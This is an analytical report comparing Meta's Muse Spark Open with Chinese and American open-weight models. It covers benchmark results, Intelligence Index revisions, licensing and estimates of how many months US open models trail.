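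Reports also differed over Meta's main rival in August, when the company promised to release the weights. Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026) described Zuckerberg's publicity campaign as a battle against Chinese rivals. The Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn described the announcement as a challenge to OpenAI and Anthropic (鲍, in *Meta开源最强AI模型，扎克伯格向OpenAI和Anthropic发起挑战*). Zuckerberg's essay supports both readings, because he asked Washington to help American labs compete with foreign ones and also criticised those who want to concentrate AI in a few hands.

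AFP, ifeng, Zhidx, Jiemian and IT Home all took their quotations from people at Meta and Apple. None quoted an independent developer who had used the model, or anyone at Moonshot, Z.ai or Alibaba. Their disagreements are therefore about emphasis, and a count of favourable and unfavourable headlines would be a poor measure of how good the model is.

### Lambert's argument

Lambert's article of 17 October is more cautious than its subtitle, "US open weights are back!" He calls Muse Spark Open the strongest American open model by a clear margin and judges that the gap between the best American and Chinese open models has shrunk by roughly half. He does not name the measure, but it is probably the Artificial Analysis index, which he uses throughout. He writes that until that week the best American open models were largely irrelevant to anyone who needed cutting-edge performance, and that they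 are now "behind but relevant".

He places the model somewhere above GLM-5.2, near DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and behind GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3. He dates the arrival of useful open-ended agents to about GLM-5.2's level of ability, and demand for open models has accelerated since then. Inference providers are growing quickly, a business in post-training open models is forming, and many companies want to own the AI they use. If customers mainly need a model that is good enough for agents, one that passes GLM-5.2 can attract many users without being the best available. This is a stronger reason to expect adoption than the halved gap, because customers choose a model for its current ability rather than for how much it has caught up.

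Lambert also reports that Western open models get "astonishingly more adoption" than Chinese ones with the same performance for their size, even though the Chinese models are usually released first. If he is right, many users care where an open model comes from, or at least who made it. That would help Wang's plan to win users with a model weaker than Meta's best.

However, Lambert compares models of equal performance and size, and Muse Spark Open doesn't match the best Chinese models on both. GLM-5.3 is slightly smaller than Muse Spark Open and scores six points higher. GLM-5.2 is a fairer comparison, but Z.ai released it four months before Meta's model. A preference for Western models might outweigh a six-point deficit, but Lambert's observation doesn't show that it does.

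Lambert expects the licence to be the main obstacle, if there is one. Meta wrote its own, and Lambert objects to its compulsory label on products, its separate agreement for companies above a revenue threshold, its acceptable use policy, and the extension of all these terms to the model's outputs and to models derived from it. He gives the threshold as $20 million a month, while Riley gives it as $20 million over twelve months.

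Lambert does not expect these terms to stop many people. He says almost nobody complies with labelling rules of this kind, and Meta will probably pursue only flagrant violations. He also concedes that licences have not so far decided which models people adopt. But he objects that Meta is taking a needless risk while it is trying to win users back. A start-up may ignore an awkward clause, but a large company with a legal department is less likely to, and he expects large companies to be among the customers that drive demand.

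Lambert's case for an American revival rests partly on a second model, Beam, the first from the American start-up Reflection. The French company Mistral also announced a strong model that week, Mistral Large 4, which scored 38. Meta released its weights before either company did. Lambert has heard rumours of more strong American open models, but when he wrote, the revival depended heavily on one company.

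The narrowing of the gap could also be brief, since either Moonshot or Z.ai could widen it again with its next release. Lambert points out that the new models are competing with Chinese ones released months earlier, and wonders what the two companies have been doing since. But Meta's model is also older than its release date suggests. Riley states that Meta started from Muse Spark 1.2, which it had launched shortly before Z.ai released GLM-5.3. Meta built the model at about the same time as its Chinese competitors built theirs, then took another ten weeks to publish the weights.

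Lambert reports that many observers suspected Meta's extra safety training before the release had damaged the open model, because it came out after Muse Spark 1.3 and was weaker. Lambert thinks it much more likely that they were comparing it with the wrong version. The open model scored only one point lower on the index than the older Muse Spark 1.2.

He also ranks Meta's closed models, Muse Wonder and Wonder Full, behind only Anthropic's Opus 5.5 on traditional benchmarks and about level with the best from OpenAI and Google. Meta published no scores when it unveiled them, but some were evidently available five days later. If he is right, Meta could have released a much stronger open model than it did, and the remaining gap with China in open weights depends partly on what American companies are willing to release.

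### Hugging Face, developers and investors

Hugging Face welcomed the model with a post whose title called it "frontier", a word usually kept for the most capable models. gen-ai.news' *Welcome Muse Spark Open* (2026), which summarises the post, attributes the label to Meta's own positioning. Hugging Face distributes the weights and gains when people download them, so its welcome is weak evidence of how the model ranks. According to the summary, researchers, developers and hobbyists need no special agreement to use the model. This is broadly true, though large hosting companies do need one.

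Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, had been much gloomier in August. In *Hugging Face CEO*, Stan (2026) reported Delangue's view that China was winning the open-model race while American laboratories were "building in silos". Stan cited Chinese models' 41% share of downloads from the site and an awkward episode in which Hugging Face used a Chinese model to investigate a break-in by American ones. Meta's release partly answers Delangue's complaint about silos, because outsiders can now study and build on a large American model. It does less to change who is winning, because that depends on which models people download.

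Aleinikov (2026), a cloud and security engineer, made the best case for the model in *Muse Spark Open vs GLM 5.3 vs Kimi K3* by focusing on cost. Aleinikov acknowledged that it was not the smartest open model but called it the cheapest to run, at $0.84 per task against about $2 for its Chinese rivals. A company that runs millions of routine tasks might well accept a slightly weaker model at less than half the price. But the comparison covers only three models and leaves out DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the obvious one to check on price because it had the same index score as Meta's model.

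Investors' reaction was easier to see in August, when Meta promised the weights, than in October. Meta's shares rose by as much as 2.6% on the day of the promise, according to 鲍, after falling about 10% since the start of the year amid doubts about the company's spending. Meta made several announcements that day, so the rise is weak evidence about any one of them. 鲍 also quoted Neil Shah, co-founder of the research firm Counterpoint, who said that most of Meta's American competitors sold closed models, so developers who wanted something else would turn to open weights, which Meta could supply. He could be right even if Meta's open model is not the best, but only if customers prefer it to the Chinese models already meeting that demand.

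### What "back" means

Commentators who write that America or Meta is "back" may mean that American developers are releasing open weights again, that their models are competitive, or that those models lead the field.

Several writers meant only that Meta was releasing open models again. In August, the technology writer M.G. Siegler wrote that Meta was "back in the 'open' game" but said that Muse Glimmer was not a frontier model, even by Meta's own standards. Constellation Research put Meta "back on the open model bandwagon" and suggested that the company had recognized the prevailing mood. In October, *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions* (Chen, 2026) described a reversal but qualified it in the headline. All three descriptions are right about Meta, as long as "reversal" does not suggest that it has stopped making closed models. The same claim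 about the United States would be misleading, because other American companies had kept publishing open weights while Meta was not doing so. The country had lacked an open model strong enough to compete with the Chinese flagships.

Lambert means that American models are competitive in the fairly weak sense that a demanding customer would consider one. The Decoder's article, at least in summary, goes further, putting Muse Spark Open in the same tier as its Chinese rivals. Aleinikov considers it competitive on cost, and by Riley's account it is competitive at using tools but not at coding.

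Zhidx's headline is compatible with Lambert's count, although it sounds like a rebuttal. Lambert counted at least 20 Chinese models that were ahead of the best Western one before that week's releases. Zhidx named six that were level with or ahead of Muse Spark Open. Zhidx may have included only the best model from each company, so the two counts may not use the same list. Even so, seventh place would be a large improvement on where American open models stood a week earlier.

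None of these commentators argues that American open models lead. Mousicos comes closest, but writes only that Meta's model could challenge Chinese dominance. Zhidx and ifeng both report that Chinese models are ahead. In August, Siegler thought even the contest among American companies was still "wide open", because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had not fully committed to releasing open models at the frontier.

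## Test scores at release

Meta's table of results is better for seeing what Muse Spark Open does well and badly, but the Intelligence Index is more useful for ranking it because a single outside firm runs the same tests on every model.

### What the tests ask a model to do

Terminal-Bench gives a model tasks on a computer that it can control only by typing commands. The model uses the output of each command to choose the next one, until it stops or runs out of time. Automatic checks then grade each task as pass or fail, with no partial credit, and the score is the percentage of tasks passed. Researchers at Stanford University and the Laude Institute developed the test, according to *Terminal-Bench 2.0*, a page about the previous version. Version 2.1 has 89 tasks.

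DeepSWE 1.1 tests models on long software engineering jobs and is also scored as a percentage. These jobs are harder than writing a short program because an early mistake can spoil all the work that follows.

GDPval-AA v2 tests models on office work, such as presentations and written analysis (Artificial Analysis, *Muse Spark 1.2*, 2026). Models can browse the web and run commands while they work. Because these tasks have no single correct answer, Artificial Analysis compares models' work and turns the results into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) reset the scale against human work. In August, Kimi K3 was 54 points ahead of the closed Muse Spark 1.2, which on the usual Elo scale means that its work would win about 58% of direct comparisons.

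JobBench tests agents on workplace tasks. MCP-Atlas, from Scale AI, tests whether a model can choose the right outside tools for a request and use them correctly. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common standard for connecting models to tools. Higher scores are better on all five tests.

| Test | Kind of work | Muse Spark Open | Chinese models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Jobs on a command line | 76.4 | Kimi K3 85.0, GLM-5.3 83.9, Qwen3.8 82.0 |
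| DeepSWE 1.1 | Long software engineering jobs | 60 | Kimi K3 68, GLM-5.3 67 |
| GDPval-AA v2 | Office work (Elo rating) | 1401 | Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.8 all higher |
| JobBench | Workplace tasks for agents | 61.8 | GLM-5.3 61.4 |
| MCP-Atlas | Using outside tools | 89.2 | Qwen3.8 84.5 |

### Where Meta's model wins and loses

Meta's score of 76.4 on Terminal-Bench corresponds to 68 of the 89 tasks. Kimi K3 passed about 76, GLM-5.3 about 75, and Qwen3.8, an Alibaba model with 2.4 trillion parameters, 73. These gaps of five to eight tasks are not overwhelming, because Meta's score could easily move by four or five points by chance on a different set of 89 similar tasks. But all three Chinese models scored higher on the same tasks, and two of them also lead by seven or eight points on DeepSWE, which would be unlikely if Meta's model were as strong at coding.

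Muse Spark Open has an office work rating of 1401, well below that of the closed Muse Spark 1.2, on which Meta based it. The closed model was rated 1631 in early August and 1615 a month later. Much of the drop may be because Artificial Analysis (2026) re-anchored the scale on 4 September. Meta's extra safety training may also have made the open model worse at this kind of work.

Lambert puts the open model only one point below Muse Spark 1.2 on the index, but that gap doesn't show which explanation is right, because GDPval-AA had a weight of only 10%. Raschka, who writes about machine learning, explains that Artificial Analysis converts the Elo ratings from another of its tests by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2000. If the firm treats GDPval-AA the same way, a fall of 214 rating points lowers the index by about one point. The 1401 rating is therefore best compared only with the other three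 ratings in Meta's table, all of which are higher.

Meta leads JobBench by 0.4 points, which is effectively a tie. It is much further ahead of other American models, with Inkling and Nemotron 3 Ultra scoring about half as much. Its lead on MCP-Atlas is clearer, at 4.7 points, and probably isn't a fluke, because Muse Spark 1.1 already led both tests in July, according to *Meta Sparks A Price War*.

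There are two reasons for caution about MCP-Atlas. The first is that Meta owns nearly half of Scale AI, which runs the test. This is not evidence of tampering, but it makes results from other tool-use tests more valuable. The second is that a Muse Spark model trailed GLM-5.3 on one such test, τ³-Banking, which covers agents that use tools in a banking setting. *Muse Spark 1.3* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports scores of 35% for the closed Muse Spark 1.2 and 50% for GLM-5.3. Meta's open model may well be the best open one at the kind of tool use that MCP-Atlas covers, but that strength does not extend to tool use in general.

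### Who ran the tests

According to Aleinikov, Meta ran the competing models in its own harness, the program that passes a model's commands to the computer and returns the results. GDPval-AA is probably an exception, because Artificial Analysis runs it in a harness called Stirrup and the ratings depend on comparisons with other models' work.

A model's score depends partly on the harness, which determines what tools the model has, how much it retains of its earlier steps, and when it must stop. GPT-5.4's score of 75.1% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 is hard to compare with Claude Mythos Preview's 82% because OpenAI used a specialised harness, while Mythos Preview ran in a standard one. Time limits also affect scores, since a slow server can make a model run out of time on tasks it would otherwise have finished.

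GodelNumbering, a commenter on the forum Hacker News, objected to the Terminal-Bench settings Meta used for the earlier Muse Spark 1.1, which allowed six processor cores and 8 GB of memory. GodelNumbering pointed out that none of the 89 tasks permits six cores, that only eight permit that much memory, and that exceeding a task's limits disqualifies a result. If Meta kept these settings in October, its scores do not belong on the public leaderboard. The scores in Meta's table could still be compared with each other, because every model would have had the same extra resources.

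Meta also seems to have changed how it chooses its rivals' scores. In April, Meta's *Muse Spark Eval Methodology* said that Meta would report the better of a rival's self-reported score and Meta's own reproduction, and would use self-reported scores by default for coding and agentic tests. In October, Meta reported scores from its own harness. Z.ai and Moonshot both report higher Terminal-Bench scores than Meta gives them, so the April rule would have made Meta's deficit in coding look larger.

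The newer method is arguably fairer because it tests both models in one harness, under the same conditions, whereas each developer's own figure may reflect months of tuning. But a company's harness tends to suit its own model, because its engineers develop the two together. A neutral tester avoids both problems.

Artificial Analysis provides a rough check on how much this matters. It measured the closed Muse Spark 1.3 at 86% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 at its highest setting, almost three points below the 88.8% that Meta reported, according to Tenten. A difference of that size could change the order of Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.8, which are within three points of one another, but it would not lift Muse Spark Open past any of them.

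### How the Intelligence Index works

The version of the index that preceded a full revision on 27 October was 4.3. Artificial Analysis built it from ten tests in four groups, weighted as follows:

- Agents have 30% of the weight. The largest test in this group, AA-Briefcase, places the model in projects meant to last several weeks, with thousands of files to work from. AutomationBench-AA sets 657 business workflows, and a model that breaks a task's safety rules gets zero for it.
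- Coding has 20%, split evenly between scientific programming and Terminal-Bench 4.0, which has harder tasks than the version Meta used.
- General ability has 30%. This covers factual knowledge, willingness to admit ignorance, and understanding of long documents.
- Scientific reasoning has 20%, half of it for research-level physics and half for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult questions across many subjects.

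Tests with private questions or answers make up 45% of the index. A developer cannot train on questions it has never seen, so the index is harder to game than Meta's table. It also uses a harder coding test, Terminal-Bench 4.0, on which the best model scores 59.1%, while several models scored above 80% on version 2.1. Differences between models shrink as scores approach the maximum, so the older test may understate the Chinese lead in coding.

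The index consists mostly of English text, as Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* explains, so Muse Spark Open gets little credit for understanding video and audio. Coding is only a fifth of the total, although many customers want these models mainly for coding. Raschka treats the index as a broad check on a new release, which seems about right.

Scores from different versions of the index cannot be compared. Muse Spark 1.2 scored 54 at its launch on 5 August. The next day, Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded the models that grade some of the answers, which raised scores slightly, and by 10 August Muse Spark 1.2 stood at 57. Kimi K3 had also scored 57, but before the upgrade, so the two models appear tied only because their scores were taken at different times. Versions 4.2 and 4.3 each introduced harder tests. Nearly all of the difference between the 57 from August and the 39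 from October comes from the changes to the index, not from Meta's safety training.

The revisions lowered some scores more than others. Muse Spark 1.3 fell from 62 to 48, a loss of less than a quarter. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra fell by more than half, from 47.7 in June, according to Artificial Analysis' *NVIDIA Nemotron 3 Ultra released* (2026), to 23 in October. The harder tests therefore widened the gap between strong and weak models even though the models had not changed. A seven-point gap in October reflects a smaller difference in ability than a seven-point gap did in June.

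### Whether it is the most capable American open model

Muse Spark Open scored 39 on the October index, compared with 26 for Inkling, from Thinking Machines, and 23 for Nemotron 3 Ultra. On 15 October, Artificial Analysis named a new Nvidia model, Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, as the leading American open-weight model, with a score of 26. Meta released Muse Spark Open the same day, so Nvidia can have held that title for only a few hours.

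No other American developer had an obvious challenger. In June, Google's Gemma 4 31B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b were well behind Nemotron 3 Ultra on the older index. In August, Artificial Analysis' *Muse Glimmer* (2026) scored Meta's small model, Muse Glimmer, 22 points below Muse Spark 1.2.

Meta's claim to have the most capable US open-weight model is therefore true. The 13-point margin is far larger than rounding or a change of graders could explain, and the evidence comes from a firm that Meta does not control. But the competition was fairly weak. The best closed American models scored 53 on the same index, more than twice the score of any American open model before that day.

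### Beam and Mistral Large 4

A second American model, Beam, arrived a day later. Reflection, which Nvidia backs, had unveiled it on 5 October without its weights. Beam was aimed at GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had released in June, according to Constantin (2026), *Reflection’s first open-weight model, Beam, aims at China’s GLM-5.2*. Reflection published the weights and its post-training recipes on 16 October (Deutscher, 2026, *Reflection AI open-sources Beam’s weights, post-training recipes*). The recipes help other developers learn from Reflection's work as well as use the model.

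Beam has 501 billion parameters, well under two thirds as many as Muse Spark Open. Reflection markets it as finishing tasks in far fewer tokens than other models of its size, which makes each finished task cheaper. Marshall (2026) notes in *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens* that, by the companies' own figures, neither Beam nor Muse Spark Open matches the top Chinese models on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Reflection is betting that companies will accept somewhat weaker performance for a lower price.

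FutureSearch, a forecasting company, gives Beam an index score of 30 and ranks it tenth among open-weight models. The score is consistent with Lambert's description of Meta's model as the smarter of the two. But at least ten open models scored higher than 30 on the October index, which would put Beam eleventh or lower. FutureSearch may have counted only one model per company, or used a later version of the index. Either way, Beam would have been the best American open model if it had come out a few days earlier, but it was some way behind Meta's model when it was released.

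The European model Mistral Large 4 scored one point less than Muse Spark Open, but Mistral had not yet published its weights when Lambert wrote on 17 October. Once it does, European customers who want to avoid Chinese models will have a local alternative that scores about as well as the American one.

### The Chinese field

MiMo-V2.6-Pro had the highest score among open models in mid-October. It comes from Xiaomi, which is best known for its phones. The scores in the table below are from the October index, and the reservation about Beam's score applies here too.

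| Model | Developer | Country | Score | Weights available on 17 October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | Xiaomi | China | 46 | Yes |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | China | 45 | Yes |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | China | 44 | Yes |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | Z.ai | China | 42 | Yes |
| Ling-3.1-flash | Ant Group | China | 41 | Yes |
| Qwen3.8 | Alibaba | China | 40 | Yes |
| Muse Spark Open | Meta | US | 39 | Yes |
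| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | China | 39 | Yes |
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral | France | 38 | No |
| Beam | Reflection | US | 30 | Yes |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Nvidia | US | 26 | Yes |
| Inkling | Thinking Machines | US | 26 | Yes |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Nvidia | US | 23 | Yes |

The table leaves out Step 5 Preview, from the start-up StepFun, because Zhidx ranked it above Meta's model without giving its score. The Chinese lead does not depend on one or two laboratories. Without the models from Moonshot and Z.ai, the top Chinese score would still have been 46. Xiaomi, Ant Group and StepFun all had models ahead of Meta's, and none of them is among the four developers that Western coverage usually names.

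The lower half of the Chinese group (Ling-3.1-flash, Qwen3.8 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) and Muse Spark Open are all within two points of one another. Their exact order means little, since new graders in August had moved Muse Spark 1.2's score by three points with no change to the model. GLM-5.3's six-point lead over Muse Spark Open is harder to dismiss, particularly since GLM-5.3 also leads on both coding tests in Meta's table.

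Muse Spark Open scores well for its size. Qwen3.8 has almost three times as many parameters and uses 95 billion of them per token, compared with 42 billion for Muse Spark Open, but scores only one point higher. Kimi K3 is more than three times as large as Meta's model and scores five points higher. A company with limited hardware could reasonably prefer Meta's model to either, but would have less reason to choose it over GLM-5.3, which is smaller and scores higher.

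Aleinikov found that Muse Spark Open costs much less per task than GLM-5.3 because it writes about half as many tokens at nearly the same price per token. It is also faster, producing 102 tokens a second against GLM-5.3's 67 and Kimi K3's 43. But GLM-5.3 Flash, another Chinese open model from Z.ai, scores higher than Muse Spark Open (42 against 39) and costs less than a third as much per index task ($0.25 against $0.84).

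### How much the gap narrowed

Before Meta's release, the best Chinese open model scored 46 and the best American one scored 26, a gap of 20 points. Muse Spark Open scored 39, which cut the gap to 7 points, a reduction of about two thirds. The published scores are whole numbers, so the true reduction could be anywhere between about 60% and 70%.

Lambert's estimate that the gap has shrunk by roughly half is lower than any of these figures. An American model would have needed a score of only 36 to halve the gap. Measuring from a different Chinese model, GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3, makes the reduction slightly larger. The reduction is closest to half with Beam as the starting point, because Meta's model cut the distance from 16 points to 7, or by 56%. But Lambert counts Beam as part of the same American advance, so he probably didn't have this comparison in mind.

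More likely he was giving an overall judgement across several measures. He wrote that the gap had halved "in many ways", and the change varies widely by test. On JobBench, Muse Spark Open is level with GLM-5.3, which was 30 points ahead of the best earlier American model in Meta's table. On coding, Meta's model is still clearly behind. The fraction could also differ if the gap were measured in months rather than points. "Roughly half" is a fair summary of all these measures together, but if it refers only to the index, it understates how much the release narrowed the gap.

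Zhidx's "seventh" also depends on whether one counts models or companies. Qwen3.8 and GLM-5.3 Flash scored higher than Muse Spark Open, as did the five models that the 凤凰网 article placed ahead of it, so Meta's model ranks eighth among models. If each company counts once, Meta ties with DeepSeek for seventh, because Xiaomi, Z.ai, StepFun, Moonshot, Ant Group and Alibaba each had at least one stronger open model.

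Meta ranked seventh, only two points behind Ant Group in fifth. With scores this close, a modest improvement could lift Meta several places, and a new Chinese release could push it down again.

Meta would have ranked first among open-weight models if it had released the weights of Muse Spark 1.3, which scored 48 on the October index at its highest setting, two points more than MiMo-V2.6-Pro. Tenten reports that Muse Spark 1.3 scored 75.4% on DeepSWE 1.1 in Meta's own runs, compared with 68 for Kimi K3 in Meta's later table.

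## How far US open models trail, in months and over time

A lag in time is easier to interpret than a gap in points because the Intelligence Index keeps changing. The lag here is how long before 15 October Chinese developers first released an open model as good as Muse Spark Open.

### Three to four months on release day

Lambert placed Muse Spark Open above GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released on 16 June, and below Kimi K3, which Moonshot launched on 16 July. Chinese open models therefore passed Meta's level between those dates. Meta released its model 121 days after GLM-5.2 and 91 days after Kimi K3, so it was three to four months behind.

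The estimated lag is a range because developers release models at intervals and two models rarely have identical scores. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the blogger scaling01, describes three ways to measure it. An analyst can count from the release of the leading side's model that scores just above the trailing model, which understates the lag, or from the one that scores just below, which overstates it. scaling01 prefers the third way, which is to fit a smooth curve to each side's scores and compare the curves. Here the first two methods give answers only a month apart, so fitting curves would add little.

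The upper limit on the lag is fairly secure. According to the *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out. If Muse Spark Open is better than GLM-5.2, no earlier Chinese open model is likely to have matched it. If another Chinese developer had released a better model than Meta's between mid-June and mid-July, the lower limit would rise, but the lag would still be no more than four months.

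A bigger assumption is that release dates show when a developer reached a given level. Counting from 27 July, when Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights, shortens the lower figure to about two and a half months. Counting from Meta's closed launch makes a much larger difference. When Meta launched the closed Muse Spark 1.2 on 5 August, Artificial Analysis scored it 54, between GLM-5.2's 51 and Kimi K3's 57. By that reckoning, Meta was only three to seven weeks behind the Chinese open models at that point. Meta then took another ten weeks to publish the weights, which accounts for most of the lag.

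The estimate also relies on the overall index score as a measure of general ability. The lag is probably longer in coding, and there may be none in the kind of tool use on which Meta's model scored highest.

The estimate of three to four months applies only to release day. The lag grows by a day every day until an American developer releases a better open model. On 14 October it was at least about four months, and probably longer, because the best American open models then available were behind GLM-5.2. The average lag over a longer period would therefore be higher than the release-day figure.

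### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* calls it the company's most capable open-weight model in the three-trillion-parameter class. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that the model scored 55 on the Intelligence Index. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon both scored 53.

Artificial Analysis had not yet revised the index, so these scores can be compared with the 39 for Muse Spark Open. Meta's release had cut the gap between the best Chinese and American open models from 20 points to 7. Within three weeks, Kimi K3.1 Pro became available to download and widened the gap to 16, reversing about two thirds of Meta's gain in points. Moonshot had promised the weights by 4 November, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported on 5 November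 that they were on Hugging Face.

Yet the lag in months hardly changed, because Kimi K3 had already passed Meta's level in July and Kimi K3.1 Pro only extended the lead. A customer choosing a model in November would care more about the 16-point gap. The lag in months is more useful for judging how quickly American developers can follow, and by that measure Meta's release was still a real advance.

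Moonshot also did some safety work before it published the weights. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company cut hacking data. Moonshot published the weights about thirteen days after launch, while Meta took 71 days with Muse Spark 1.2. If Moonshot keeps to that pace, an American developer that launches an equally good model at the same time but takes ten weeks to release the weights will be about two months late.

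### The revised index

On 27 October, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced most of the index with new or harder tests. Version 5.0 has nine tests, and those with private questions or withheld answers make up 60% of the weight, up from 45%.

| Test | What the model does | Weight | Private |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | Long office projects with many files | 15% | Yes |
| AutomationBench-AA | Business workflows | 5% | Yes |
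| GDP.pdf | Questions about long documents | 5% | No |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to open-source software | 15% | Yes |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Jobs on a command line | 10% | No |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Scientific research on a command line | 15% | No |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | Research-level physics | 10% | Yes |
| AA-Omniscience | Factual knowledge and admitting ignorance | 15% | Yes |
| HLE-Diamond | Difficult questions in many subjects | 10% | No |

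FrontierCode is the most important addition for models sold as coding agents. It has 132 tasks in real software projects and grades whether a project's maintainer would accept the model's change. A model that fails any essential check scores zero on that task.

Claude Opus 5.5 again led with 58, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 57. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46, but its weights would not be released for more than a week. The best models already available to download were GLM-5.3 and a new version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which scored 33. DeepSeek's earlier version had tied with Muse Spark Open in mid-October. The new version is labelled 1017, presumably for 17 October, two days after Meta's release.

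Artificial Analysis said the gap between open and closed models had widened from 3 points to 12. The models were the same as four days earlier, so the change came entirely from the tests. Harder tests often spread scores out, which cannot fully explain the change because the order of the models also changed. Kimi K3.1 Pro went from two points ahead of GPT-6 Astra to eleven behind.

The gap may have widened because Moonshot had tuned its model to well-known public tests, which helps less when the questions are private. But the private share rose by only 15 percentage points. For that change alone to widen the gap by nine points, Kimi K3.1 Pro would have had to trail by 60 points more on the new private material than on the public material it replaced. The new tasks probably matter at least as much. FrontierCode and Terminal-Bench-Science, which is public, together have 30% of the weight, and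 both require long stretches of work with tools.

DeepSeek's 33 was the highest score among released weights on the revised index, so Muse Spark Open scored no higher than that if Artificial Analysis included it in the comparison. A score in the mid-20s seems likely, because GLM-5.3 Flash, which was three points ahead of Meta's model on the old index, has 28 on the new one. But American closed models fell less than Kimi K3.1 Pro under the revision, and Meta's open model may have too.

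Meta's newer closed models score higher. Muse Ember, a cheap model that Meta sells through its own API, scored 36 in November, according to Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026). It scored three points higher than DeepSeek's updated model at about a quarter of the cost per task. Muse Wonder, Meta's strongest model in that comparison, scored 44. Meta would have ranked first among open models in mid-October if it had released Muse Spark 1.3 openly. By November, even an open release of Muse Wonder would have left Meta two points behind Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is effectively level.

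The gap is wider among small models. Artificial Analysis' *Nanbeige has released Nanbeige4.3-33B scoring 20 on the Intelligence Index* (2026) compares three that are small enough for a laptop. Nanbeige4.3-33B, from the research team of a Chinese recruitment site, and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B both scored 20, while Meta's Muse Glimmer scored 6. Artificial Analysis (2026) also gave a score of 20 to Inkling 2 Mini, an open model from the American company Thinking Machines. If that score also comes from the new version of the index, the gap reflects a weakness in Meta's small models more than in American ones generally.

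### How far the best open models trail closed ones

The longest-running measurements compare open models with closed ones, or Chinese models with American ones, rather than American open models with Chinese open models. During 2026 the two comparisons were nearly the same for the top models, because the best open models were Chinese and the best closed models were American. Combined with Muse Spark Open's place just above GLM-5.2, these measurements give a rough idea of how far Meta's open model trails the strongest models of any kind.

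From 1 January to 28 May 2026, the best open model trailed the leading model by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Epoch compared models using its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. For each day, it took the best open model and found the last date on which the leading model at the time was not significantly better. To test significance, it repeatedly drew random samples from the benchmark scores and recalculated the index. Epoch counted the open model as having caught up if it beat the older leader in at least 5% of the samples.

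That rule is generous, since a model that scores lower in 94% of the samples still counts as level. When Epoch AI required the open model to have the higher estimated score, the lag rose to six months. A third method divides the average gap, 8 points, by the frontier's rate of improvement, which Epoch estimated in another analysis at 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared. This gives a lag of about seven months. Four, six and seven months are all defensible answers, and much of the disagreement between analysts comes from similar differences in method.

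Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released in April 2026, shows why the rule matters. It scored 151.6, above GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) but below Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025). By these scores alone, it was at least five months behind. But Epoch's uncertainty range for Gemini 3 Pro starts at 150.8, so the generous rule can treat the two models as equal.

In Epoch's table, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, scored 140.8. Moonshot's Kimi K2, released a few weeks before, scored 140.6, and DeepSeek's R1 update from May scored 142.2. gpt-oss-120b was therefore a little over two months behind the R1 update, the Chinese model just ahead of it, although its score has a wide uncertainty range. By April 2026, Kimi K2.6 was nearly 11 points ahead of gpt-oss-120b. Muse Spark Open reduced the US gap to roughly what it had been in August 2025.

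Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. The average includes early years when Chinese laboratories were much further behind. Meta made the leading open models for part of that time, which is probably one reason Epoch's average lag for open models from January 2023 to October 2025 was only three months.

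CAISI reports longer lags. It evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the frontier. In July it found Z.ai's GLM-5.2 similar overall to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was released in December 2025, six months before GLM-5.2. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2's weights and ran them on its own servers with the settings Z.ai recommended. It tested the American closed models with their outer safeguards switched off, so that refusals would not lower their scores. It checked its set-up by reproducing two of Z.ai's published results, which makes a technical fault an unlikely explanation for the longer lag.

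*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) puts the lag for the same GLM-5.2 at only 3.4 months. It counts from the release of the first closed model to reach the same Intelligence Index score, which was GPT-5.4 in March. Z.ai's own account was more favourable still, placing the model's coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 when Opus 4.7 was only two months old.

Part of the difference comes from PortBench, a private CAISI test in which models rewrite a program in another language. GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and GPT-5.5 scored 78.0%. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public test in which models fix reported problems in software, they scored 75.3% and 81.0%. Scores bunch together near the top of an easy test, so it is better to compare the odds of success (the ratio of successes to failures). GPT-5.5's odds are about five times as high as GLM-5.2's on PortBench but only 1.4 times as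 high on SWE-Bench Verified, so bunching does not explain most of the difference between the two tests.

*How far behind are open models?* finds the same pattern across a broader set of 17 benchmarks, eight of them private. It puts open models eight to ten months behind on the private benchmarks and four to six on the public ones. Epoch acknowledges that open developers may tune their models more aggressively to public tests, and that closed laboratories do not always release their best models. Both factors would make Epoch's four-month estimate too low.

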